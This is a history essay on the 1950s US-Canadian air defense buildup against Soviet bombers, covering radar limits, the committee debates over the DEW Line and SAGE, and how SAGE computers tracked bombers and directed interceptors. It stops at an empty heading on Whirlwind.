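# SAGE and the DEW Line: air defenses built against bombers and overtaken by missiles

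## Soviet bombers and North American air defense in 1950

In the 1950s the United States and Canada built a defense against Soviet bombers carrying nuclear weapons. Its best-known parts were the Distant Early Warning Line (DEW Line), a chain of radar stations along the Arctic coast of Alaska and Canada, and the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a computer network that combined radar data and directed interceptors and missiles. As both neared completion, the Soviet Union acquired intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which travel between continents in roughly half an hour, far too fast for any fighter to catch. An ICBM could also destroy the defenders' command centers. Engineers can harden a building, or strengthen it to survive a nearby nuclear explosion. They measure hardness by the overpressure a building can withstand, which is the blast wave's pressure above normal air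 pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). About 5 psi wrecks most houses.

In 1950 North America had almost none of the air defense system it later built against Soviet bombers. The defenders had a few dozen radars, mostly of Second World War types, and a mixed collection of fighters, which they controlled using telephones and grease pencils. These weaknesses had been a minor military embarrassment, but they became a national worry after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

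### The atomic test of August 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, but did not announce the test. In *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test*, Lobner puts the yield at about 22 kilotons and thinks the design may have been very close to that of the Nagasaki bomb.

The Americans detected the Soviet explosion from radioactive dust. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified record for the National Security Archive in Washington, traces the discovery to a routine flight from Japan to Alaska on 3 September by a WB-29, the weather version of the B-29 bomber. The plane carried filters that trapped particles from the air, and technicians found radioactivity on them after it landed. This led to the detection network's 112th alert. The previous 111 had all come from natural events such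 as earthquakes. Further flights collected more samples, British aircraft found radioactive traces north of Scotland, and the US Navy found them in rainwater from Alaska and Washington. The analysts concluded that the device was a plutonium bomb, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

The first Soviet test came well before mid-1953, which American intelligence agencies had named as the most probable date. On 9 September Roscoe Hillenkoetter, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), reported "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific to Truman. Eleven days later, Burr notes, the agency's analysts produced a paper that still gave mid-1953. Hillenkoetter told Congress in October that the forecast had been off by a few months. That was true only of mid-1950, the earliest date the agencies had thought possible; their most probable date was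 off by nearly four years.

### The Tu-4 and the route over the pole

The Soviet Union's aircraft for delivering an atomic bomb to North America was the Tupolev Tu-4, a copy of the B-29 first shown to the public at the Tushino air show in Moscow in August 1947, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The Tu-4 was not a true intercontinental bomber. In October 1949, Air Force intelligence thought it could hit the northwestern United States and return, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) holds that it could not make the round trip at all. On a one-way flight, it could reach every important city and factory in the United States, and American planners assumed that Moscow would sacrifice the crews.

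*The Emerging Shield* (Schaffel, 1991), the Air Force's history of air defense, reports that intelligence officers had identified only 30 Tu-4s in operational units in early 1950 but expected 415 by the middle of that year and 1,200 by mid-1952. They also expected the Soviet Union to have 45 to 90 atomic bombs by mid-1952. The aircraft estimate was high but not absurd, since later figures for total production collected by Nuclear Companion run from about 600 to nearly 1,300. The bomb estimate was much worse. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. The Americans, who had expected the first Soviet bomb years later than it came, now expected the stockpile years too early. They had very little reliable information from inside the Soviet Union, and an analyst at RAND, the Air Force's research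 contractor, described the resulting habit: "we always have to look at the worst possibility".

The shortest routes from Soviet bases to American cities crossed the Arctic and then Canada, which had hardly any radar. The United States had begun with a few radar sets around a small number of vital targets, according to Air Defense Command's *Seaward Extension of Radar*. In June 1950, when Canada had three temporary stations working, the American and Canadian air forces agreed on a program of 31 stations there.

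The shortage resulted partly from an argument about obsolescence. In 1948 the Air Force asked for 411 radar stations at a cost of some $600 million. Vannevar Bush, who headed the military's research board, thought it made little sense to build a system from obsolete equipment, and the budget office agreed. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, thought the radars would probably be out of date in a few years but would give some protection until then. Major General Gordon Saville, the Air Force's leading expert on air defense, then offered an interim plan of 85 stations for $116 million, most of them with wartime radars, which he defended as "a great deal better than nothing". By Schaffel's account, the Air Force was just finding the money to start construction in the spring of 1950, and a temporary network nicknamed Lashup filled in meanwhile.

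### Radar and the horizon

A radar sends out short pulses of radio waves and detects their echoes. The waves travel at the speed of light, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from an object 150 km away. The direction the antenna points gives the object's bearing, or azimuth. A search antenna turns continuously, and each time its beam sweeps over an aircraft, a spot of light appears on the operator's screen, the scope. A separate radar usually measures height.

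Radio waves of this kind travel in nearly straight lines, and the Earth is round. An aircraft beyond the horizon is therefore hidden behind the ground, however powerful the transmitter. From a height h, the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends the waves slightly downward, which engineers allow for by pretending that the Earth is a third larger than it is. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres this gives

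distance = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √aircraft height)

There are two terms because the antenna and the aircraft each have a horizon, and the radar can just detect the aircraft when the two meet. For an antenna 30 m above the ground:

| Bomber's altitude | Greatest detection distance | Warning at 800 km/h | Warning at 500 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 m | 474 km | 36 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 1,500 m | 182 km | 14 minutes | 22 minutes |
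| 150 m | 73 km | 5 to 6 minutes | 9 minutes |

The lower speed is roughly that of a propeller-driven Tu-4 flying near its maximum, and the higher is that of the jet bombers that everyone expected to follow it. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, described the actual situation in similar terms, saying that radar could detect high-flying bombers about an hour before they reached the American coast, but low-flying ones only a few minutes after they had crossed it.

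The main radar of the Lashup network had only enough power to detect high-flying aircraft out to 165 miles (about 265 km), well short of the horizon distances in the table. At low altitude the horizon sets the limit, so a stronger transmitter doesn't help, and raising the antenna from 30 to 60 m adds only 9 km. Low-altitude cover therefore requires more radars, placed closer together. Because the area a radar covers grows with the square of its range, detecting aircraft flying at 150 m takes about thirteen times as many stations as high-altitude cover with a range of 265 km. Echoes from hills and buildings made low-altitude detection even harder, and Schaffel describes the radars of the period as of little use below 5,000 feet (1,500 m).

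An attacker could exploit this. A committee of scientists began work in early 1950 and later gave rise to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. According to the laboratory's summary of their reasoning, the scientists assumed that a bomber would cross the Arctic at high altitude, where it burns less fuel. The bomber would detect the radar before the radar detected it, because the aircraft's receiver would pick up the pulse directly, while the station relied on a faint echo. The pilot could then descend below the beam. Only about a tenth of the journey would have to be flown low, so the bomber would lose little range.

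As a stopgap, the Air Force drew up a plan in February 1950 for a Ground Observer Corps of 160,000 civilian volunteers at some 8,000 posts. The volunteers would report by telephone any aircraft they saw or heard.

### The manual control system

In 1950, people carried out every step between a radar detection and the response to it by voice or by hand. *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), an Air Force training text from Keesler Technical Training Center, describes the sequence. A radar operator watched the scope for a moving echo and called out its range and azimuth to a plotter, who marked the position on a large vertical board of transparent plastic. Plotters commonly stood behind the board and wrote backward in grease pencil so they would not block the view of the officers in front. The plotter added a mark with each new call, and the row of marks formed a track.

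Staff then tried to identify the aircraft by comparing its track with the flight plans on file, which reached them by telephone or teletype (a typewriter that sends text down a wire). They also read the track over the telephone to neighboring stations and to a control center responsible for several of them, where other plotters drew it again on other boards. If nobody could identify the aircraft, the control center ordered an airbase to send up a fighter. A controller at the radar station then watched both aircraft on his scope, got the height from a colleague at the height-finding radar, and told the pilot by radio where to fly. This procedure is called ground-controlled interception.

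Reporting positions by telephone and plotting them by hand worked when only a handful of aircraft were in the sky. More aircraft meant more positions to report, but each telephone line could carry only so many. If reading out and marking one position takes ten seconds, a line carries six positions a minute. The officer at the far end can then follow six aircraft with an update on each every minute. With sixty aircraft, he waits ten minutes between updates on any one of them, and a bomber flying at 500 km/h covers 83 km in that time. More lines and more plotters would help up to a point, but stations had to hand over every aircraft that crossed from one area into the next, and a bomber reported by two stations could easily appear as two. According to Keesler Technical Training Center, tests showed that voice reporting and hand plotting could not keep the picture accurate and current in a large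 attack.

In the first nationwide exercise of the Ground Observer Corps, in June 1951, a sighting took more than eight minutes on average to get from the observer to the radar station that directed the fighters. Information took far longer to reach the Pentagon. *The Air Force Command and Control System* (Sturm, 1967) describes a wall map that the Pentagon command post set up in early 1952 to follow air defense exercises by teletype. The positions on it were "several hours old, at best", and had been distorted as they passed up the chain of command, but an officer who watched the first trials was delighted with the "up-to-date graphic picture".

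More radars would close the gap at low altitude, but they would also send more reports to plotters who already could not keep up. The Air Force later turned to computers and SAGE to solve this problem.

### Warning, interception and the bomber force

Early warning means detecting an attack long before it reaches its targets, without necessarily being able to stop it. A rough report that many aircraft are coming from the north and are an hour away is enough. Interception requires a continuous track with height and speed, identification of the aircraft, and a fighter that can reach them in time. A defense can be good at warning and bad at interception, as an exercise in June 1950 showed. According to Schaffel, American bombers flew sixty mock strikes over a week against Seattle and the atomic plant at Hanford, Washington, in what was then the country's best-equipped sector. In a high-altitude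 attack, Seattle's residents would have had time to take shelter, though the defenders would probably not have prevented the bombing. In a low-altitude attack, residents would probably not have had time to take shelter. The sector had tried operating around the clock earlier that year but had returned to eight hours a day, five days a week, for lack of staff.

Timing explains much of the failure. After war broke out in Korea later in June, each fighter squadron kept between two and eight aircraft ready to take off at fifteen minutes' notice. A bomber detected at 73 km would be overhead before they left the ground. At first, pilots could fire only on an aircraft that had committed a clearly hostile act, a rule that could hold them back until an atomic bomber had already attacked. Truman relaxed it in August. The fighters themselves were also a weakness. Crews of the F-82, a propeller-driven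 fighter made by joining two fuselages, planned as a last resort for the radar operator to bail out and the pilot to ram the bomber with the empty fuselage.

Even optimists expected most of the bombers to get through. Saville told officers in the spring of 1950 that the best conceivable air defense might destroy 60 percent of them, and that 30 percent was more likely. By November 1951 General Benjamin Chidlaw, who had just taken over the Air Defense Command, had consulted several groups of analysts and concluded that even 10 percent might be too high an estimate. In the Second World War, a loss rate of 10 percent per raid would have been a victory for the defense, since about two-thirds of the bombers would be gone after ten raids. But an attacker with atomic weapons did not need ten raids to do the damage that had once required them.

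This arithmetic fit what most Air Force officers already believed, that "the best defense is a good offense". They preferred to rely on Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force. At a meeting a week after Truman's announcement, some of the Air Force's senior planners proposed giving air defense the same priority as SAC, but the others quickly dismissed the idea. In 1948, a presidential commission had warned that a complete radar screen might distract the country just as the Maginot Line, the fortified frontier that failed in 1940, had distracted France.

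Schaffel points out a flaw in this argument. Vandenberg told Congress in early 1951 that the surest protection was to destroy Soviet bombs and bombers "at their source". Yet the United States did not plan to strike first, and the Air Force expected the Soviets to use their whole stockpile in the opening attack, so retaliating American bombers would have found the airfields empty. The case for SAC as a deterrent was stronger, because a Soviet government that expected devastating retaliation might never attack. But SAC could retaliate only with bombers that survived the first attack, so even the firmest believers in the offensive had reason to want early warning. In 1950 that warning would have helped less than they hoped, because SAC could need days to move its aircraft to forward bases and arm them with atomic weapons. An hour's notice would mainly have let some of them take off and escape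 the airfields under attack.

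## The decision to build a continental defense, 1950 to 1954

SAGE and the DEW Line resulted from a series of decisions. Between 1950 and 1954, a series of committees examined North American air defense, and almost all of them judged it inadequate. They disagreed about how much it could be improved and whether the money would be better spent on Strategic Air Command. Some also foresaw that missiles would overtake whatever the United States and Canada built.

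### Valley's committee and Project Charles

George Valley, a physicist at MIT, led the committee that had worked out how a bomber could fly beneath the radar. Schaffel reports that in March 1950 the committee estimated that the planned air defense system would destroy about 10 percent of attacking bombers. After further work, its members thought the Air Force might reach 30 percent by making the best use of its existing equipment and crews. To do much better, the Air Force would have to replace its telephones and grease pencils.

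Valley described the network then under construction as "lame, purblind, and idiot-like". He thought more fighters and radars would help with the first two faults, but the network also lacked a center that could combine data from many radars fast enough for one commander to use in battle. He proposed building that center around a digital computer and suggested Whirlwind, which Jay Forrester was developing at MIT with Navy money, originally to analyze the stability of aircraft. The proposal was bold because the first all-electronic calculator had run only four years earlier.

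Valley wanted MIT to set up a laboratory for the work. Some of the faculty objected to more military research, and James Killian, the university's president, insisted that a separate group first confirm the need. F. Wheeler Loomis of the University of Illinois led this group, called Project Charles. General Vandenberg wrote to Killian with a list of what the Air Force lacked. He wanted machines to collect, transmit and display radar data, as far as possible "without human intervention". He also wanted ways to track low-flying aircraft and detect bombers coming in over the sea.

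Project Charles reported in August 1951 that existing technology could solve the air defense problem and that MIT should found the laboratory. According to Ray's *A History of the DEW Line 1946-1964* (1965), the group also stressed the danger of surprise attack and thought a few more hours of warning, together with better weapons, would help greatly. By December MIT had what became Lincoln Laboratory. The Air Force paid most of the cost, and Loomis was the first director.

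The scientists who judged whether the work was worth doing stood to do it themselves. This is less troubling because RAND, an outsider, reached much the same view in October 1951. Its analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would have 100 atomic bombs and between 100 and 500 Tu-4 bombers by the end of 1953, and found that the defenses could not cope. They asked for faster data handling, better identification of aircraft and better protection at low altitude. A Defense Department group of officers and civilians had begun its own inquiry in early 1950, and it agreed.

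### The Summer Study of 1952

Valley's computer would help the defenders once an attack had begun. From June through August 1952, about twenty scientists and engineers, with as many part-time consultants, met at MIT under the physicist Jerrold Zacharias to study how early the defenders could know an attack was coming. One of the consultants was J. Robert Oppenheimer, a leading figure in the wartime atomic bomb project. Albert Hill, who now headed Lincoln Laboratory, told the Air Force that this Summer Study would look first at a warning network, then at interceptors that could exploit the warning, and finally at defenses against intercontinental missiles. The group's final report, however, dealt mainly with warning against aircraft.

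The group proposed a chain of radars across the far north of the continent, with ocean patrols extending it from Alaska to Hawaii and from Greenland to Scotland. Its members reasoned that no defense can begin until the defenders are certain an attack has begun, so the radars should stand as far north as supplies could reach. They chose roughly the 70th parallel, about 3,100 km north of the latitude of Chicago. A Tu-4 flying at 500 km/h would need a little over six hours to cover that distance, and a jet flying at 800 km/h a little under four. The group promised three to six hours of extra warning. In that time SAC could disperse its bombers, Air Defense Command could move its fighters into position, and cities could start civil defense measures.

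The scientists estimated that the line would cost about $370 million to install and $106 million a year to run. Those figures depended on a new device that sounded an alarm when the radar picked up an aircraft. With the alarm, nobody had to watch a scope around the clock, so the planners thought ten people could run a station. They expected to place the stations 75 to 125 miles apart and supply them by ship in the ice-free season.

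They also assumed that the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to seriously threaten North America by the end of 1954, and they wanted the northern part of the line working by then. Survey parties would have to set out in early 1953 and builders that summer, which left almost no time to test the radars and radios in the Arctic.

### The dispute with the Air Force

The Air Force had sponsored the laboratory but disliked the radar line it proposed, mainly because of the cost. The line would have taken less than 1 percent of a year's national security spending, which *NSC 5408* (1954), a National Security Council policy paper, put at about $50 billion for fiscal 1953. But the generals did not believe that the spending would stop there. The newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, whom the Air Force suspected of getting their material from the scientists, were calling for an extra $4 billion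 a year for air defense and promising that it would buy an almost leakproof shield. Major General James Briggs, who led an official review of the proposal in October 1952, called the line "unwarranted at this time". He argued that every dollar for it would come out of the offensive forces, and that much of the equipment was still in an early stage of development.

The generals also thought a shield would mislead the public, and they again brought up the Maginot Line. Vandenberg said in early 1953 that the Soviet government feared retaliation and that the state of American defenses had certainly not restrained it. Even General Chidlaw, whose Air Defense Command stood to gain from a larger budget, feared that someone in high office would "push the panic button". He thought defense spending had a point of diminishing returns. The Air Force wanted to strengthen the radars and fighters around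 the most important targets before building anything in the Arctic. That order made sense because, even with hours of warning, fighters could not shoot down a bomber they could not find when it arrived at low altitude.

The scientists answered the Maginot comparison by arguing that France's mistake had been to stake everything on one system, and that a country relying on retaliation alone was repeating it. An even stronger argument was that the bombers could not retaliate if the enemy caught them on their airfields. SAC had 17 bases in the continental United States in 1948 and 30 in 1954, so a growing part of the force lay within reach of a surprise attack on the country.

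Vandenberg came to accept this argument. He admitted that if he were the enemy, he would aim some, if not most, of his bombs at SAC's bases, and he began to describe air defense as a way to protect the striking force. Schaffel regards this change as a turning point because it put warning ahead of shooting down bombers.

RAND gave the Air Force a better argument against the scientists' proposal than comparing it to the Maginot Line. In November 1952 its analysts agreed that SAC needed protection, but thought the best way to provide it was with alternative bases, bomb shelters and more aircraft on alert. If money did go to radar, they wanted low-altitude cover over the United States and patrols off both coasts first. They also wanted proof that an Arctic station could get a message through to the south. This answered the scientists on their own terms, but only in part, because bombers on alert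 also need some warning to take off in time.

The dispute became personal. A rumor went around the Pentagon that the scientists wanted to abolish SAC, and in May 1953 *Fortune* magazine printed a version about a secret group called ZORC, after the initials of its supposed members. David Griggs, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, repeated the story in 1954 at the hearings that ended with Oppenheimer losing his security clearance. The Alsops accused the generals of caring about almost nothing but bombers. Schaffel finds no good evidence for the plot against SAC and dismisses ZORC as hearsay. He also thinks the Alsops were wrong about the generals, who wanted air defenses but preferred to build them more slowly and from the inside out.

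President Truman gave each side something. In November 1952 the Defense Department provided $20 million for new communications equipment and experimental stations in the Arctic, the trial that Briggs had recommended. On 31 December, three weeks before he left office, Truman ordered a warning line to be operating by the end of 1954 and complete by the end of 1955. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and his planning chief, Paul Nitze, had supported the scientists. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked Truman not to announce the order because they feared the public would think the military had turned from offense to defense.

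### The reviews of 1953

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and wanted a balanced budget. He inherited a committee under Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee concluded that a near-perfect defense was unattainable and that military planning should concentrate on the offensive. It approved of Lincoln Laboratory's computer system and backed a Canadian proposal for a radar line across the middle of Canada, but it favored the Arctic line only if the trials succeeded. The Alsops announced that Kelly's report fully confirmed the Summer Study, while Charles Murphy, the Air Force reservist who had written the *Fortune* article, called it an impressive rebuttal of the study.

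The new administration then appointed its own committee under Harold Bull, a retired Army general. In July 1953 Bull's committee called the existing defenses an "unacceptable risk to our nation's survival". It wanted the line across the middle of Canada and patrols out to sea first, followed by the automated control system, 75 fighter squadrons, small radars to fill the gaps at low altitude, and the Arctic line if it proved workable. Schaffel puts the cost at $34 billion and Ray at $18 to $25 billion over five years, so the two historians may have counted different programs or periods.

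Bull's committee also forecast that if the United States carried out the program vigorously and kept it up to date, the Soviet Union would be unable, between 1956 and about 1960, to destroy the country's capacity to wage war. Some time after 1960, long-range missiles might leave the whole program "largely nullified". The National Security Council repeated this forecast the following February. The committee nevertheless held that uncertainty about later years was no reason to neglect the "urgent requirements of the present". It concluded that fixed programs running for many years were unsound, and that the government should start relatively short ones designed for the aircraft and submarine-launched missiles expected through 1957.

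On 12 August 1953, three weeks after Bull submitted his report, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. It was less powerful than the one the Americans had exploded in 1952, but an aircraft could carry it. The council's planners estimated that the Soviets could now make bombs of 500 to 1,000 kilotons if they made fewer of them. The first Soviet bomb had yielded about 22 kilotons. Each bomber that got through would therefore do far more damage, so the defenders would have to stop a larger share of the bombers. The press and public called for better defenses, as they had in 1949. Admiral Arthur Radford, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told reporters that the government had foreseen the test and that it would not greatly change American plans.

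Eisenhower and his advisers discussed the program on 24 September and expressed a good deal of doubt, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953). Eisenhower asked about a recent trial at Seattle in which a B-52, the new American jet bomber, had left an F-86 fighter far behind. Radford conceded the point and suggested guided missiles instead. He also doubted whether people could do the work that the radar lines demanded, since operators who began at 80 percent efficiency might fall to 30 percent after months in northern Canada with nothing on their screens. Eisenhower worried that the country might become a garrison state while defending its way of life. Vice President Nixon asked whether the program was large enough to answer the Alsops, or whether people would call it "cut-rate".

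The council adopted the program anyway. *NSC 159/4*, signed by its executive secretary, Lay, records that Eisenhower approved it as a guide for the departments, on condition that the Defense Department define several of the programs more precisely by 15 November. On 30 October the administration's general statement of security policy made "an integrated and effective continental defensive system" one of the country's aims, alongside the power to retaliate massively. Accounts that date the decision to October 1953 generally refer to this second paper.

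### RAND's forecast of December 1953

RAND completed a large study of air defense for the years 1954 to 1960 on 1 December 1953. *U. S. Active Air Defense, 1956-1960* (Attaway, Brom and colleagues, 1955) sets out the calculations behind it. The analysts imagined a Soviet planner who had a fixed budget for bombers and a stockpile of bombs, knew the American defenses fairly well, and chose targets and routes on a map to do the most damage. They then calculated the outcome of each air battle from the probabilities that radars would detect a bomber, that a fighter would reach it and that a weapon would destroy it. They repeated this for sixteen attacks and measured the damage as a share of the value produced by American war industries.

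In the three attacks set in 1956, the defenders shot down about a third of the bombers. The rest destroyed 23 to 27 percent of war industry and, in an attack aimed at 29 SAC bases, bombed 26 or 27 of them. For 1958 the analysts assumed better fighters and missiles, which shot down 60 to 70 percent of the bombers in most of the attacks. One 1958 attack with about 440 bombs of 100 kilotons each still did 13.5 percent damage. In another, with nearly as many 5-megaton bombs, the damage rose to 24 percent, although the defenders shot down slightly more aircraft.

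Attaway and colleagues concluded that the United States would have to spend $40 to $80 billion on active air defense between 1954 and 1960 to hold the damage to 15 percent. They admitted that nobody knew what level of damage would cripple the country and that they had chosen 15 percent for convenience. If the Soviets increased their bomber force by half, the cost would rise to between $60 and $100 billion. The government was then spending around $3 billion a year on continental defense, which would total a little over $20 billion in seven years. The analysts thought their main cases, which left out large-scale jamming, might be too optimistic. If errors, breakdowns and countermeasures proved worse than they had allowed for, an attack might destroy 40 to 60 percent of the value of the cities.

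They advised the government not to base its military or diplomatic plans on the assumption that air defense would protect American targets. The defenses would be too weak at low altitude until about 1958. After 1960 the ballistic missile would probably exist, and "the entire concept of air defense will have to be revised". This left about two years in which the system might work as intended. They did not recommend giving it up, because they thought the chance of protection in those years was high enough that planners should not ignore it. They listed ways to improve the system, including more weapons, better training and atomic warheads for the defenders.

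Some planners hoped that at least the computers would remain useful once missiles replaced bombers. When Lincoln Laboratory was competing with a rival control system from the University of Michigan, its officials suggested that with advanced radars and a new interceptor missile, their design might conceivably defend against ballistic missiles. Chidlaw, who thought Lincoln's plans were "rather nebulous" and preferred Michigan's system for use against bombers, proposed that Lincoln work on defense against intercontinental missiles instead. Both overestimated how much of the work on bomber defense would apply to missiles, and SAGE never became a missile defense.

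Other RAND analysts saw that missiles would require a different kind of protection. Their 1954 paper, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, proposed shelters for bombers and missiles on the ground. The shelters would work against early missiles, which would be inaccurate and carry limited warheads. They might not work against manned bombers, which could aim better and carry more, so an air force that prepared only for missiles might have remained exposed to bombers.

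Building a defense with a short life ahead of it could make sense, mainly because the bombers already existed and the date of the missile was a guess. Lead times were long, so a government that waited for certainty would have had little protection in the late 1950s, when it expected the Soviet bomber force to be at its most dangerous. A warning system that was useful for only a few years might also preserve SAC's ability to retaliate, and with it the deterrent on which everything else depended.

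The strength of the argument depends on what the defense would have cost. If every part had worked from 1956 to 1960 and been worthless afterward, the Arctic line would have cost about $800 million on the Summer Study's figures, or $200 million for each useful year. That is less than half a percent of national security spending. Bull's whole program, at Schaffel's figure of $34 billion, would have cost $8.5 billion for each useful year, or almost a fifth. Schaffel also calculates that at the 1954 rate of spending the program would have taken more than eight years, so it would have been finished after the date when Bull's own committee expected missiles to make it obsolete. The missile forecast therefore gave little reason to reject a cheap warning line, but a strong reason to ask which of the weapons could be ready in time.

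### The approvals of 1954 and the missing price

In January 1954 the National Security Council decided that SAGE should go into service "with all practicable speed", according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a history written for the Defense Department (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975). Eisenhower approved the DEW Line in February. But the policy paper that the council adopted on 17 February put both projects in a second group of programs, with lower priority than the line across the middle of Canada and the fighter and antiaircraft forces. This second group was to be completed over the next two years "insofar as practicable". The Arctic line still depended on the trials and on Canada's agreement, and the departments were to use Lincoln's control system unless someone developed a better one. Crews finished the main part of the DEW Line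 in 1957.

In the same paper, spending on continental defense was to rise from $2.5 billion in fiscal 1953 to $3.3 billion in fiscal 1955, while all other national security spending fell from $47.9 billion to $41.7 billion. The Air Force's fear of a contest for funds was reasonable, though these totals do not show whether the bombers lost funding as a result. Much of the saving may have come from the end of the fighting in Korea in July 1953.

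Wainstein and colleagues found that in 1953 officials had a general feeling that "money was no object" and that they must build the defense. The minutes of September 1953 show, though, that Eisenhower and his defense secretary, Charles Wilson, talked at length about the strain on the economy and on manpower. But Radford assured the meeting that the budget was not the overriding limit, and the National Security Council put off until December the question of how to pay. Its staff removed the financial appendix from the version of the policy that Eisenhower approved. In February 1954 the council's paper again had a financial appendix, with a note that the appendix was not part of the policy.

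For two years this did little visible harm, because most of the equipment was still under development and the bills were small. By 1956 the Air Force could write firm contracts for the hardware and add up the total cost, which was plainly too large for the defense budget. Nearly every part of the air defense program was cut that year, and Congress, which had hardly questioned the cost since the start of the Korean War, began to take an interest in it.

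## SAGE: how it worked and how it was built, 1951 to 1961

SAGE used computers to do most of the work that people had done with telephones and grease pencils. The Air Force divided the country into sectors and planned a direction center for each, a four-story concrete building whose computer tracked aircraft over the sector and controlled the sector's weapons. A combat center supervised several direction centers but controlled no weapons itself. Officers still decided which aircraft were hostile and what to send against them, which is why the system was called "semi-automatic."

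### One bomber's path through the system

Suppose a Soviet jet bomber approaches Boston from the northeast in 1959, flying at 800 km/h. A long-range radar on the coast picks up its echo. At the station, a set of electronic cabinets called the AN/FST-2 replaces the operator who used to call out positions. It selects echoes that look like aircraft and converts the range and azimuth of each into binary numbers. It also passes on any reply from the aircraft's transponder, a radio that identifies the aircraft as friendly by answering a coded signal.

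The numbers travel to the direction center over a telephone line at 1,300 pulses a second, according to *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three of the system's engineers. If one report takes about 50 pulses, a line can carry 26 reports a second. Someone reading positions aloud at ten seconds each would need more than four minutes to read 26.

The direction center for the Boston sector was at Stewart Air Force Base in New York State. It exchanged data with more than a hundred other sites. Their messages arrived in no fixed order, so special circuits collected each one and wrote it on a magnetic drum, a spinning cylinder that stored data on its surface. The circuits also recorded the time of arrival, because the central computer might not read the message for several seconds, and a bomber could fly more than a kilometre in five seconds.

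Each radar measures range and azimuth from its own position, so the computer first converts every report to a position on one map of the sector. Two stations' reports of the same bomber then fall in nearly the same place and no longer look like two bombers. Next the computer tries to match the report to a track. For every aircraft it already follows, it stores a position and a velocity, from which it can calculate where the aircraft should be now:

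predicted position = last position + velocity × time since the last report

If the radar antenna turns once every twelve seconds, the bomber moves about 2.7 km between reports. A report close to the predicted position probably belongs to that track, and the computer uses the difference to correct the stored position and velocity. A report that fits no track may come from a new aircraft or from an echo off the sea. An operator can start a new track by pointing a light gun at the spot on the display. The gun, which Robert Everett invented at Lincoln Laboratory, is a light sensor with a pistol grip. The display draws its symbols one after another, so the moment the sensor detects a flash identifies the symbol it is pointed at.

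The new track needs a height, which a separate radar supplies, and an identity. Flight plans reach the center by teletype, and the computer processes them to help the identification staff check whether an aircraft was expected at that place and time. If none was, an officer judges whether the track is hostile. Everett and his co-authors thought people did this better than the computer because people recognized certain patterns faster.

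More than a hundred people work at consoles in the center, in separate rooms for surveillance, identification, weapons and command. Each console has a 19-inch screen that shows all or part of the sector. Every two and a half seconds the equipment redraws about 200 displays, containing up to 20,000 characters, 18,000 points and 5,000 lines in total. Each operator sees only what the job requires. A small second screen shows text, such as the weather at an airbase or why the computer rejected the operator's last command. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the operator at the weapons director's console can ask for information about an aircraft and use the light gun to assign it an identification number.

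The weapons director then chooses among the weapons within reach. SAGE centers could order attacks by fighter squadrons and by two kinds of surface-to-air missile, the Air Force's BOMARC and the Army's Nike, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Air Defense*. To help with the choice, the computer calculates where each weapon would meet the bomber. In the simplest case, B is the bomber's position measured from the fighter, V is the bomber's velocity, S is the fighter's speed, and the two meet after the shortest time t for which

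|B + V × t| = S × t

If a bomber is 300 km away and flying at 800 km/h straight at the fighter's base, a fighter that takes off at once and flies at 1,000 km/h meets it after ten minutes, 167 km from the base. If the fighter needs five minutes to get into the air, they meet only about 130 km from the base. The bomber may turn, so the computer has to repeat the calculation as new radar reports arrive. Everett and colleagues put the delay between input and output at several seconds for weapons guidance and several minutes for some less urgent tasks.

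The direction center could guide a fighter by voice instructions to the pilot or by a digital radio link to the autopilot. The pilot took over once he could see the target or find it on the fighter's own radar. The center also guided BOMARC, a winged missile that flew at more than twice the speed of sound and could carry a nuclear warhead. The first version had a range of about 400 km and the second about 700 km. The center launched the missile and steered it through its climb and cruise until it began to dive on the target, when the missile's own radar took over. In August 1958 an IBM computer at Kingston, New York, guided a BOMARC from Cape Canaveral, about 1,500 miles away, to a target drone over the sea. The missile's name combined Boeing with the Michigan Aeronautical Research Center, part of the University of Michigan, whose control system had lost to Lincoln's.

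If the bomber crosses into the next sector, the computer automatically sends its track to that sector's direction center, which continues the interception.

### The quarrel over the Army's missiles

The Army did not want an Air Force computer to assign targets to its Nike batteries. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded the batteries, argued in 1955 that jamming or broken communications could cut them off from SAGE at the worst moment. Nike missiles had short flight times and their crews could switch targets almost instantly, so he thought the batteries should have as much freedom as possible. Early warning and target information from the Air Force would help, he wrote, but "detailed control will most certainly degrade it".

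General Earle Partridge, who commanded all continental air defense forces, replied that the defenders would never have enough firepower and must not waste any of it. Two control systems might send two weapons after one bomber and none after another. *The Birth of SAGE*, McMullen's history of the program for Air Defense Command, records that fighter crews were also worried because they believed antiaircraft gunners shot at anything in the air and identified it later on the ground.

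In June 1956 Defense Secretary Wilson chose a compromise between the services. SAGE would control all the weapons, but its commands would reach the Nike batteries through Missile Master, the Army's own control system. This met Mickelsen's objection fairly well, since the batteries would still have a local system if SAGE failed. But the two systems had not been designed to connect. SAGE sent data at 1,300 bits a second and Missile Master at 750, so engineers had to build a converter and agree on a common message format. At the end of 1957 nobody had yet tested the two together.

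### Whirlwind and magnetic-core memory

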